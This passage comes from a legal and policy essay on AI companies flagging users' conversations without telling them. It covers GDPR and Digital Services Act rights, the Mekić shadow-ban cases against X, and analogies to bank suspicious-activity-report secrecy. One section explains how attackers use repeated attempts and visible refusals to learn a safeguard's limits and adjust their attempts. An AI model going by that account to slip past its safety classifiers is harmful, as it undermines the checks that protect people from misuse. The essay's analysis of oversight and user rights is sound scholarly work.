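A special advocate knows the law and the file but may not know the facts that would clear the complainant. The American advocate can send the complainant written questions, but officials first consult the intelligence agencies and remove anything that would reveal secrets. If the complainant were a novelist, the question "Were you writing a thriller about a stadium?" would probably be removed because it would tell her what the agency had read. "What do you do for a living?" might be allowed, and her answer could be enough if the advocate connected it to the file. If nobody asked, the judges could read her whole file and apply the law correctly without learning that the plot was fiction.

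## What existing law gives the flagged user of a private service

Like the UK tribunal, the European Court of Human Rights couldn't hear a complaint by the novelist against OpenAI, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not companies. But Article 8 also obliges states to protect people's privacy from other private parties. If her country's law didn't protect her from an AI company's monitoring, she could bring a case against that country.

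### Employers who read messages

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had recorded about a week of an engineer's messages on a work chat account, including some to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. He knew private use was against the rules, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had told him beforehand that it might monitor his messages and read their contents. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 by 11 votes to six. It expects national courts to check whether the employee had such notice and to weigh the extent of the monitoring, the employer's reasons, the consequences for the employee and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

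The European Court of Human Rights tolerated some covert monitoring in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket was losing thousands of euros' worth of stock a month. The manager told staff about some new cameras but not about the ones pointing at the tills, which filmed for ten days. The judges accepted the lack of notice because the filming was short and narrow and the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct; a slight suspicion would not have been enough.

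AI companies disclose in their policies that they scan conversations, which probably provides most of the notice that was missing in *Bărbulescu*. They don't tell users about individual flags, though, and neither judgment requires them to. Judges might also give an AI company more freedom than an employer, because a user can switch chatbots more easily than an employee can change jobs.

The judges in *López Ribalda* noted that the workers could also have complained to Spain's data protection authority. Data protection law is more promising for the novelist too, because it binds companies directly.

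### A flag as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers American companies that offer services to people in the EU. These companies must tell users how they use personal data, which they normally do in a single privacy policy for everyone. A user can also ask for a copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to answer. She can ask it to correct inaccurate data, delete data it no longer needs or stop a use she objects to.

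Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

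An automatic ban could well meet this test, particularly if the user needs the product for work. Longer storage of a flagged conversation almost certainly wouldn't. A police referral may affect a user more than anything else the company does, but if a human reviewer really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, even though the review also protects users from the classifier's mistakes.

### When a score counts as a decision

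A company might try to avoid Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judges held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it generates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in the applicant's protection.

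OpenAI's arrangement with app operators looks similar. OpenAI can warn an operator about one of its end users, and the operator may then close that person's account. If operators nearly always follow these warnings, a court could treat OpenAI's assessment as the decision. The same reasoning might apply within one company if its reviewers confirm almost everything the classifier flags. However, SCHUFA and the bank were separate businesses, so a court might not extend the reasoning that far. A score that nobody acts on would still fall outside Article 22.

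If Article 22 applies, the user can ask how the system reached its result. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

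The EU judges chose a different standard. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different may be more useful.

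For the novelist, a good explanation might be that the system flagged her because she repeatedly asked about getting a weapon past stadium security, and that it would not have flagged a single such question. She could reply that the questions were for chapter nine. Someone planning an attack could use the same explanation to avoid detection, so an AI company would probably object to giving it. Under the ruling, a company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the user may see.

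### Five days hidden on X

A Dutch case shows how these rights work when a company restricts a user without telling them. On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic, shared criticism on X of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and hid his account from searches. Mekić found out only because other users told him they couldn't find his account.

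Two days later he asked X for all the data it held on him and on the restriction. On 16 October X reviewed the case, decided the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. In November it answered his request by referring him to its privacy policy. It answered a separate complaint by describing its scanning in general terms. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes this reply as neither confirming nor denying what had happened to Mekić's account. X identified the post only in January 2024, after Mekić had gone to court.

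Mekić represented himself and won. On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam district court found that X should have told him about the restriction as soon as it imposed it, so that he could object (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X had argued that people set the system's parameters, but the court replied that nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict his account. It considered the effect significant because he used the account for work and because a suspected link to child abuse could have had serious consequences, such as losing the right to enter the United States.

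The court gave X one month to disclose the data and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. The order covered any labels and reputation scores, and Mekić's entries in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. X denied using labels and scores, but Mekić had submitted images that showed labels on accounts. He had less evidence that X had put him on a blacklist or reported him to the child-abuse clearing house NCMEC, and the court rejected those parts of his request. A company's denial can therefore still defeat a request if the user has no evidence against it.

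X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out and appealed. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the appeal judges read the full notes and considered each of X's objections. They rejected most of the objections because X had described general risks without showing how these particular entries would help anyone evade its systems. X could withhold its employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, but not the dates, because people who run bots might learn from the times how fast its systems respond.

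The appeal court ruled on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the five-day restriction. Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that X had to comply immediately. She wrote in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026) that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, but she saw the ruling as applying existing law to one set of facts. Courts elsewhere in the EU don't have to follow the ruling.

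### Asking for a stored score

Suppose the novelist lives in Amsterdam and asks Anthropic for every classification score it has kept on her conversations. The table lists the points at which the company could refuse or withhold information. None of the rulings above involved a chatbot, so the last column is a judgment based on them and the GDPR's text.

| Point of refusal | What Anthropic could argue | How strong the argument is |
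|---|---|---|
| Identity | It can't tell whether she is the account holder | Weak if she is logged in |
| Type of data | The score describes a text, not a person | Weak, because the GDPR covers assessments of a person |
| Completeness | She can already export her chats | Weak, because the export doesn't answer a request for scores |
| Her motive | She wants material for an article | Weak, because she doesn't have to give a reason |
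| Trade secrets | The score reveals how the classifier works | Weak for the score itself, stronger for technical details |
| Crime prevention | Disclosure would help a suspect | Depends on national law and on her case |
| The logic behind the score | No automated decision significantly affected her | Strong if the score only sat in storage |
| The flagged text | Anthropic has already deleted it | Usually decisive, if true |

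She could therefore probably get the score but might not get an explanation of it. If the score had triggered an automatic ban, she would have a much better claim to both.

*Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion for the appeal in Mekić's case, examines the crime-prevention argument. Dutch law lets a company withhold data when necessary and proportionate to prevent crime. But in the six months to March 2025, X took about 4.5 million moderation actions in the Netherlands under its own rules and only 1,506 because it suspected something illegal. A company can't treat every breach of its terms as a crime. AI companies may have a better case, since flags for attack planning or hacking more often concern possible crimes. They would still have to explain why disclosure would do harm in the novelist's case.

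The end user of another firm's app would have a harder time with the first row of the table. OpenAI may know the biology student only as a hashed identifier, and the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect more data just to identify someone. The student could supply the identifier, but only if the operator revealed it. OpenAI might also reply that the operator is responsible for the data, though that would be less convincing for monitoring OpenAI does for its own purposes.

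Once the novelist has the score, she may struggle to correct it. If the classifier produced 0.91 for violence, the record of that score is in one sense accurate, even though the suspicion is wrong. The CJEU faced a similar problem in a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam. It held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to correction to change wrong answers afterwards.

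The flagged user could instead ask Anthropic to add a statement that the conversation was about a novel. She could also object to the storage of her score. If Anthropic relied on its own legitimate interests to keep the score, as it probably would, it would have to show compelling reasons to continue storing it. It would be much easier for her to argue that there is no need to keep a false positive for seven years than to argue that her score of 0.91 is wrong.

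Irion and colleagues worried that few people could do what Mekić did. Their opinion on his access request ran to 27 pages, although the right of access is supposed to be easy to use. Access may also become harder to get, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review

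Mekić also won a second case, on 5 July 2024, under the Digital Services Act. The act gives users three ways to deal with a company's decision:

- **A statement of reasons.** A *hosting service*, which stores information for its users, must explain when it hides a user's content, suspends the service or closes an account over content that is illegal or breaks its rules. It must give the facts, the rule it applied and the ways to challenge the decision, and disclose any use of automation.
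- **An internal complaint.** An *online platform*, which also spreads users' content to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. It can't leave the outcome to software alone.
- **Outside dispute settlement.** The user of an online platform can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision doesn't bind the company.

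X argued that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate. Leerssen reports that the judge rejected this because the act has no general exception of that kind. But companies don't have to explain action against deceptive bulk advertising or, in some cases, action that authorities have ordered. Unlike the German intelligence services, X had no right to postpone notice.

The statement of reasons would still do little for most people who are flagged without being told, because a company must provide one only when it restricts something. If a reviewer reads the novelist's chapter and closes the case, there is no restriction to explain. Longer storage and police referrals aren't restrictions either. The act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but it doesn't require them to tell the user. Hosting services also have to send reasons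 only to users whose electronic contact details they have, which would exclude an end user known only by a hash.

Leerssen points out that a missing search result is fairly easy to prove, since anyone can search for the name. It is harder to prove that a platform has ranked a post lower. It would be harder still to prove that a chatbot's answer was secretly worse than it should have been, because there may be no normal answer to compare it with.

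### Does the act cover private chats?

A chat between one person and Claude doesn't spread anything to the public, so it is hard to classify as an online platform. It could be a hosting service, since the company stores the user's messages, but the model writes half of the conversation and the act wasn't drafted with chatbots in mind. Anthropic doesn't list which Claude.ai features fall under the act, but its overview mentions removing illegal web addresses from search results, so search is probably one of them. Anthropic runs classifiers on conversations across the service, whether or not the act applies. A banned user can't tell from the overview whether she has a legal right to be given reasons for the ban.

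In August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, though it wasn't obvious that it could. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had discussed whether a service that writes its own answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine, and concluded that it should. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU and the compliance deadline as January 2027.

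ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, but many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't seem to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is still unclear whether the chat function will be covered in its own right. They suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the risks of chat anyway, because it is related to search.

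The new status mainly brings duties towards regulators and the public, such as risk assessments, audits and data access for researchers. The rules on internal complaints and outside dispute settlement apply to online platforms, so the designation doesn't by itself give the novelist an appeal. She would have a better argument if OpenAI removed a custom chatbot she had published in its store, because the store spreads users' content to the public.

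### What the contract promises

A paying user may also have a claim under her contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025. All six let the provider suspend or end the service after a violation, but none made clear which violations led to which penalty. Claude's terms also allowed Anthropic to degrade the service but didn't explain what that meant. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered human intervention in decisions to suspend or terminate.

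Under EU consumer law, an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. X's terms let it change what users could access, but the Amsterdam court disregarded that term because it allowed changes without a valid reason. The court found that X had broken its contract with Mekić, a premium subscriber. It awarded him the $1.87 he had asked for, which was his subscription fee for the days when he was hard to find on X.

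Few people would sue for that amount, though privacy claims can bring larger awards. A court in Ghent awarded Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, €27,279.03 after Meta restricted the visibility of his content without telling him. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that Meta broke the GDPR by not disclosing the automated decision-making, its logic or its expected consequences.

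### American users

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process applies to the government and not to private companies such as OpenAI. US law requires companies to explain some decisions, such as a lender's refusal of credit, but gives people no general right to learn why a company acted against them. Users therefore depend heavily on contracts that the companies write. OpenAI's US consumer terms have required private arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions, unless the user opts out in time.

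Federal consumer law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, but only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce that ban. Many states have similar laws that let individuals sue. These laws are most useful when a company breaks a clear promise. For example, Anthropic promised to announce when Fable 5 switched to a weaker model, so a secret switch after that could have been deceptive. Companies take less legal risk if they promise less. OpenAI says that it "may" notify users, which is much harder to break.

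California residents have rights closer to European ones. They can ask many businesses for their personal information and have it corrected. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that this information includes inferences a business has drawn about them. A Californian novelist could argue that a risk score is such an inference, although the law doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets.

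A user who sued in federal court over a false flag would face the precedent set by *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for terrorists and other criminals on a government list because their names were similar. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a false alert that stayed in TransUnion's files had not caused them concrete harm.

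A false flag in an AI company's records resembles those 6,332 alerts. By this reasoning, the novelist would probably lose if the company had only stored the flag, and would have a better chance if it had sent the flag to the police.

### Suing for everyone

An organisation can sometimes sue a company without finding a user the company has harmed. This kind of lawsuit is the nearest private-sector equivalent of an abstract challenge. In a German consumer federation's case against Meta, the CJEU ruled in 2022 that EU countries may let such groups sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from anyone affected and without identifying an affected person beforehand. An EU directive on representative actions also covers breaches of the Digital Services Act.

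The digital rights group Bits of Freedom has shown that such a case can succeed. It sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users found it hard to select and keep a feed that didn't rely on profiling. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that the group won in Amsterdam in October 2025 and that Meta changed its apps for Dutch users the following January. Meta appealed and lost in March 2026. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that the appeal court raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because the earlier limit gave Meta too little incentive to comply.

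The same month, another Dutch foundation, Offlimits, won a court order against xAI over its chatbot, Grok. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court banned the generation of images that undress Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. Neither case concerned hidden flags, but a similar group could ask a court to make an AI company tell users about automated restrictions, and the ruling could help people who don't know they have been flagged. The group would need some evidence of the practice, which is easier to find when a company's own documents describe the measure, as Anthropic's did with Fable's hidden safeguard.

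Regulators can obtain evidence that users lack. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can require a company to provide all the personal data and other information the authority needs, so it could examine a sample of stored scores without waiting for a complaint. Regulators can also choose to prioritize other work. Mekić asked the Dutch consumer and market authority, ACM, to act against X, but it declined in March 2025, partly because he was already suing the company.

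## Reasons for keeping a flag secret, and how far they reach

If a court ordered OpenAI to tell users about every flag, the company would have serious objections. Attackers could learn from the notices, suspects could destroy evidence, and harmless users might be upset to hear that a stranger had read their conversations. Notices and the appeals that follow them also cost money. Each objection is sound for some flags, but none justifies hiding every flag forever.

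### What attackers learn from a notice

Someone who wants forbidden help from a model can ask many times. If they see a refusal, they know a safeguard caught that attempt and can change the next one. If they get a disappointing answer, they can't easily tell whether a safeguard weakened it or the model was bad at the task. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5's hidden safeguard when it announced that it would make the safeguard visible.

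The worry is greatest with attackers who have plenty of time and money. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the safeguard also stops foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. A state laboratory could run thousands of tests against a visible safeguard.

But Anthropic already gives attackers this feedback by announcing Fable 5's switches in biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attack could kill people or shut down a hospital. Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier to make the safeguard hard to bypass. In August, it said the alternative was to hold back the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

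So visibility has a drawback, which affected biologists doing harmless work for about two months. They could at least see what was happening and use another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* asks users to report mistaken blocks because the reports help the company narrow the safeguards.

It's also unclear how long a hidden safeguard would go unnoticed by a capable attacker. A state laboratory can study the model's answers for weeks, which the novelist can't do. But a laboratory that has never seen the model at full strength may not realise what it is missing. Secrecy probably delays such an attacker somewhat, but it works most reliably against ordinary users.

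A company can also disclose a flag without revealing how it detects misuse. Suppose Anthropic told the novelist, "On 3 March we flagged a conversation as possible attack planning." She would learn the date and the category, but not the threshold or which of her sentences raised the score. Cheon and colleagues similarly want companies to publish the facts that decide a police referral, such as a target or signs of preparation, but not the detection algorithm. The Dutch appeal judges in Mekić's case against X likewise let X hide the exact times of its automated actions, but not the dates.

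Small disclosures can still add up. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and learns immediately whether each was flagged gets 1,000 useful answers. If the company instead sends one notice at the end of the month, saying it flagged some conversations for cybersecurity, the attacker gets only one answer, and late. The delay matters much less to the novelist, because she isn't trying to improve her next attempt. She could reply to ask which conversation the notice was about.

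The attacker-feedback argument therefore justifies keeping thresholds and other technical details secret for as long as the classifier is in use. It can also justify waiting some weeks to tell a user about a stored flag or a stricter filter, or longer if the company is still tracking a particular group of attackers. It hardly applies to bans and blocked requests, since the attacker can already see those.

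Delayed notice doesn't work when the company deliberately weakens answers. An engineer who hears a month later that Claude gave her a worse answer may already have built something on it. If the company tells users immediately, attackers get the same feedback they would get from a refusal. The company therefore can't keep the weakening secret without putting the engineer at risk, so a visible refusal or switch is the better choice.

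### Warning a suspect

A notice could do much more damage after a police referral. A man who is planning an attack might destroy evidence, flee or bring the attack forward. If he has threatened his partner, he may assume she called the police and take revenge on her. A murder would be irreversible, whereas a wrongly suspected novelist can still get an apology and perhaps compensation a year later.

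Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. When a US bank suspects that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes, it must send a *suspicious activity report* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Banks and other firms filed more than 4.1 million of these reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

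A bank that files a suspicious activity report may not tell the customer, or disclose anything that would reveal that the report exists. FinCEN's *Maintaining the Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) says that disclosure could tip off suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file the reports. An employee who breaks the rule could face up to five years in prison.

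Some of these reasons apply to AI companies better than others. A suspect who learns of a report can destroy evidence whether a bank or an AI company made it. The worry about discouraging reports may be stronger for AI companies, because most of their referrals are voluntary and a company that feared angry users could stop making them. The danger to staff is probably smaller, since a customer may know the clerk at his local bank but doesn't know who reviews conversations at OpenAI.

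### What the secrecy costs bank customers

*How Confidentiality Laws Harm Bank Customers* (Anthony, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, collects complaints from people whose banks closed or suspended their accounts without explanation. One said he had received "no kind of warning or red flag". Anthony wants Congress to let banks decide what to tell customers. His examples don't show how many of these customers the banks wrongly suspected, and the secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to find out.

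A British case shows how little information a customer may have for challenging a bank's decision, even in court. *High Court Dismisses Injunction Application To Prevent Current Account Closure* (Meakin, 2026) describes a man living on disability payments who sued Starling Bank to stop it closing his accounts. The bank had given him 28 days' notice and then two more weeks, although its terms promised two months. It would say only that it had "regulatory reasons".

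On the day of the hearing, the bank's lawyer revealed that the National Crime Agency had told Starling about a suspicious activity report on the account, which left the man no time to prepare an answer. The court held that the report gave the bank enough reason to suspect crime, and Starling's terms allowed it to close an account without notice on that basis, so he lost. According to Meakin, the report's existence was a complete defence to the contract claim, so the man would apparently have lost even if the report was mistaken.

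British customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms. Its decision *DRN-5582409* concerned a couple whose joint account HSBC had closed immediately, refusing to explain why. The ombudsman read the bank's reasons in confidence, decided that they justified the closure and rejected the complaint. She told the couple only that the information was "of a nature which justifies" the bank's review.

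The consequences were more serious in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6186104*, where TSB had closed a man's accounts and recorded a Cifas marker, a fraud warning that other firms can see. He too lost his complaint. The ombudsman told him in general terms that the secret evidence was about activity on his savings account at another bank, but acknowledged that he "can't review and respond to it".

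These two decisions show that somebody outside a private company can read its secret reasons and still leave the customer unable to answer them. If the man had an innocent explanation for a particular payment, he would have had to guess which payment to explain. The decisions can't show how often the ombudsman helps wrongly suspected customers.

The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) notes that British banks may refuse to give reasons even where the law allows them to, for example because they want to avoid liability. A customer can't tell this silence from silence that the law requires.

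British firms must normally give 90 days' notice before ending most payment contracts signed since 28 April 2026, with reasons specific enough for the customer to understand. But HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) exempt a firm from sending this notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the account was used for serious crime. An earlier draft required the firm to "believe" this, but the Treasury lowered the standard to suspicion after firms objected. A customer whom the bank wrongly suspects of money laundering may therefore get no more explanation than before.

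### Hiding the report but not the facts

In September 2026, American regulators pointed out that banks can tell customers more than many banks do. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC, 2026) explains that the ban on disclosure covers a suspicious activity report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. A bank may discuss the date and amount of a suspicious payment, ask what it was for, or tell the customer that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. It may do so even if a well-informed customer could guess that it has filed a report.

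Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* interprets the statement as a signal that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. But the statement doesn't require them to be, and it doesn't guarantee protection for a bank that misjudges what it can say, so a cautious bank may stay silent.

In Australia, since 31 March 2025, telling a customer about a report has been a crime only if it would, or could reasonably be expected to, prejudice an investigation. Disclosure is generally unlikely to do so once the investigation is over, according to *Tipping off*, guidance from the country's financial crime agency, AUSTRAC.

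But the Australian rule allows the bank to speak afterwards without requiring it to, and the bank may not know when the police have finished. AUSTRAC also suggests that banks give customers other genuine reasons for ending the relationship, such as activities that fall outside the bank's "risk appetite". Even if that reason is true, it may not give an innocent customer any error to correct.

The ban on disclosing bank reports doesn't cover an AI company's referrals, but OpenAI could borrow the American distinction. If it banned the novelist and referred her to the police, it could tell her that it had closed her account over a conversation about a stadium, without mentioning the referral. She could then explain the chapter. Some suspects would guess that the police might be interested, though many would guess that anyway when their accounts stopped working. If even the ban would tip off a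 suspect, the company and the police could agree to delay the ban.

AI companies also have less need for blanket secrecy because they have fewer reports to review. American firms file over 11,000 suspicious activity reports a day, so deciding case by case when to tell each customer would be an enormous job. OpenAI made a little over two police referrals a day in the third quarter of 2026. It could set a date to review whether each referral should stay secret and ask the police whether a reason for silence remained, as German officials do after a wiretap.

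A bank report also usually exposes less about a person than a chatbot conversation does. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests that AI conversations may need stronger protection than bank records because they can reveal intimate thoughts and relationships. This is a reason for stricter rules on when secrecy ends.

The danger of warning a suspect thus justifies hiding a referral while an investigation or a threat to someone continues, and occasionally for years. It can also justify hiding a flag while the company investigates whether to make a referral. It doesn't justify hiding a flag that a reviewer has dismissed, because there is no investigation to spoil. It also doesn't justify continuing to hide a referral from a harmless novelist after the police have closed her file.

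The danger to a victim may last longer than the investigation. Even then, telling the user about the flag is sometimes safer than keeping it secret, because a violent man who knows that an AI company reported him has less reason to blame his partner. Whether and when to tell him should depend on what the police know about her situation.

### Would notices frighten people who did nothing wrong?

Suppose someone whose father is dying asks Claude whether their father would be better off dead. A classifier flags the conversation, and a reviewer sees that it is about grief and dismisses the flag. A notice would tell this person, at a terrible time, that a stranger had read the conversation to check whether they were dangerous. They might never confide in a chatbot again. For rare kinds of misuse, most flags may be wrong, so most notices could go to people who were flagged by mistake.

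There is some evidence that personal notices discourage lawful behaviour. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would react to several imagined situations, including government surveillance, a new law against cyberbullying and a legal notice addressed to them personally. The personal notice and government surveillance had the strongest *chilling effects*, meaning that people said they would avoid lawful activities out of fear.

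People don't always do what they say in a survey they would do, and the notice in this survey accused them of breaking the law. A message saying that a reviewer has cleared their conversation would presumably frighten them less. Still, the result is a good reason to word notices carefully.

Not knowing who is watching can also have a chilling effect. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compares monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the first of Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US government was monitoring the internet. The data run from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

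Views of these articles had been rising before June 2013, dropped abruptly that month, and then kept declining. Penney didn't find the same pattern in groups of articles on other subjects, which makes it less likely that people had started using Wikipedia less overall. Reading about terrorism is legal, and nobody had told these readers that the government was watching them in particular.

The study's page views don't show who stopped reading or why, and changes in the news could have caused some of the decline. The articles also covered a narrow subject, and the monitoring was by a government, which, unlike an AI company, can put people in prison.

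Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) found a similar effect in Google's data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. After the leaks, people searched less for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Marthews and Tucker also used aggregate data and couldn't ask individual users about their reasons.

Neither study compared people who receive notices with people who don't. Both studies suggest that people become cautious when they know a monitoring system exists but not whether it has singled them out. Users of AI products are already in that position. After Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard, some AI safety researchers hesitated to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

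Notices might reduce that uncertainty or increase it. Someone who has used Claude for a year without getting a notice could relax, if they trusted the company to send one, while someone who got three might stop writing about violence altogether. An AI company could test this by telling a random half of users about their dismissed flags and comparing how both groups used the product afterwards. Until a company does this, the fear that notices would chill speech more than silence does is plausible but unproven.

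In the meantime, a company can spare people an unwelcome message without hiding the flag from them. It could list dismissed flags on a page in the account settings and let users choose whether to get an email. The novelist could then check the page every week without the grieving user ever having to see it. Distress can justify gentler wording, or a few days' delay for a user in crisis, but it can't justify refusing to tell users whether they were flagged when they ask.

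### Millions of notices, and appeals from fake accounts

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026. If a person spent ten minutes on each appeal (an invented figure), reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours, or the work of some 74 people for half a year. If spammers and resellers owned 10 million of the accounts banned in that period and used software to write an appeal for each one, Anthropic would need another 1,850 people, and honest users would wait behind fake appeals.

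More notices would bring more appeals. This is the best practical argument against telling everyone everything, and small providers would feel it most.

But sending a notice takes little work, and most of the work is in reviewing the replies. OpenAI already returns an automatic error code when it revokes a developer's access over suspected cyber misuse. A company could also notify users of stored flags automatically, without an employee checking first. It could group each month's flags into one message, which would also give attackers less feedback.

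A model could also do the first review of an appeal. The novelist could add a sentence saying that the conversation was for a thriller, and the model could reconsider the flag in that light. An attacker could write the same sentence, so this would be a poor way to clear someone of planning a massacre. But if a flag only lengthens storage, the company loses little by sometimes believing a liar. It could keep human reviewers for appeals against serious consequences, and the GDPR may require human review anyway if an automatic ban significantly affects the user.

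Companies can limit mass appeals by accepting only one per person, but they then need a way to verify that each appeal comes from a different real person. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who want access to its stronger cyber tools, but asking the novelist for her passport to correct a false flag would mean collecting more data about someone who has done nothing wrong. A payment record or a long history of ordinary use would often be enough, with an identity check as a last resort. People with new free accounts, including some honest ones, would find it harder to appeal.

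Banking gives a rough idea of what better notices cost. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) estimates that new British rules on giving notice and reasons for ending a contract will cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years, about £7.6 million a year for the whole industry. The estimate covers learning the rules and changing policies and systems. It isn't a good guide to the cost of reviewing millions of AI appeals, because banks know who their customers are and few customers open thousands of accounts.

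Cost can therefore justify automating notices, sending them monthly, and giving minor flags little or no individual review. It can also justify giving the owner of 5,000 spam accounts no detailed explanation, and EU law already makes an exception for some deceptive bulk advertising. But saving money doesn't require secrecy, and a notice costs no less later, so cost gives a company no reason to hide a flag now and reveal it later. Cost is an especially weak excuse when the company has already paid someone to read the conversation, because an automatic message to the user would cost almost nothing more.

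## Which remedy fits which kind of flag

Surveillance law developed its remedies for people watched by governments. An AI company could correctly object that it can't imprison anyone and that its users accepted its terms and can leave. But these differences matter less for hidden flags than for decisions users can see.

### How far a company resembles a state

Users who dislike a visible filter can switch to another chatbot, but they have no reason to switch over a flag they don't know about, and leaving wouldn't correct it. People who use an AI model through another firm's app may not even know which AI company to avoid.

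Similarly, agreeing to a search doesn't mean agreeing with its result. A football fan who lets a guard search his bag hasn't agreed that the guard is right about what is in it. By accepting OpenAI's terms, the novelist arguably agreed that the company could scan her chapter, but not that the chapter was an attack plan.

A better argument is that companies can't imprison users. Most flagged users lose a product or some privacy at worst, so their cases don't need a tribunal of senior judges. But a referral passes the case to people who can imprison the user, which removes most of the difference between a company and a state.

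In some respects, users have less protection against an AI company than against an intelligence service. A German intelligence service needs the G 10 Commission's approval to tap a phone, whereas an AI company writes the rule, runs the classifier, reviews the flag and decides the appeal by itself. The company also has a reason to report too many people. It made international news that OpenAI hadn't reported the Tumbler Ridge killer, but few people would hear about a novelist it had reported by mistake.

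Cheon and colleagues place the burden of justifying a referral on the company, because the company takes the conversation out of its original setting and knows the standards for detection. By the same reasoning, the company should have to show that a disputed flag was right, since the user can't see how the classifier works.

A large AI company also bans far more accounts than the number of phones an intelligence service taps. But the company can reach most of its direct users with a message in their accounts, whereas German officials had no way to notify some of the people they had monitored.

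After-the-fact notification therefore transfers well to AI companies. It is easy to automate, and it reveals less than a notice from an intelligence service would, because it is already public that the company scans conversations. It still needs a deadline that the company can't extend on its own.

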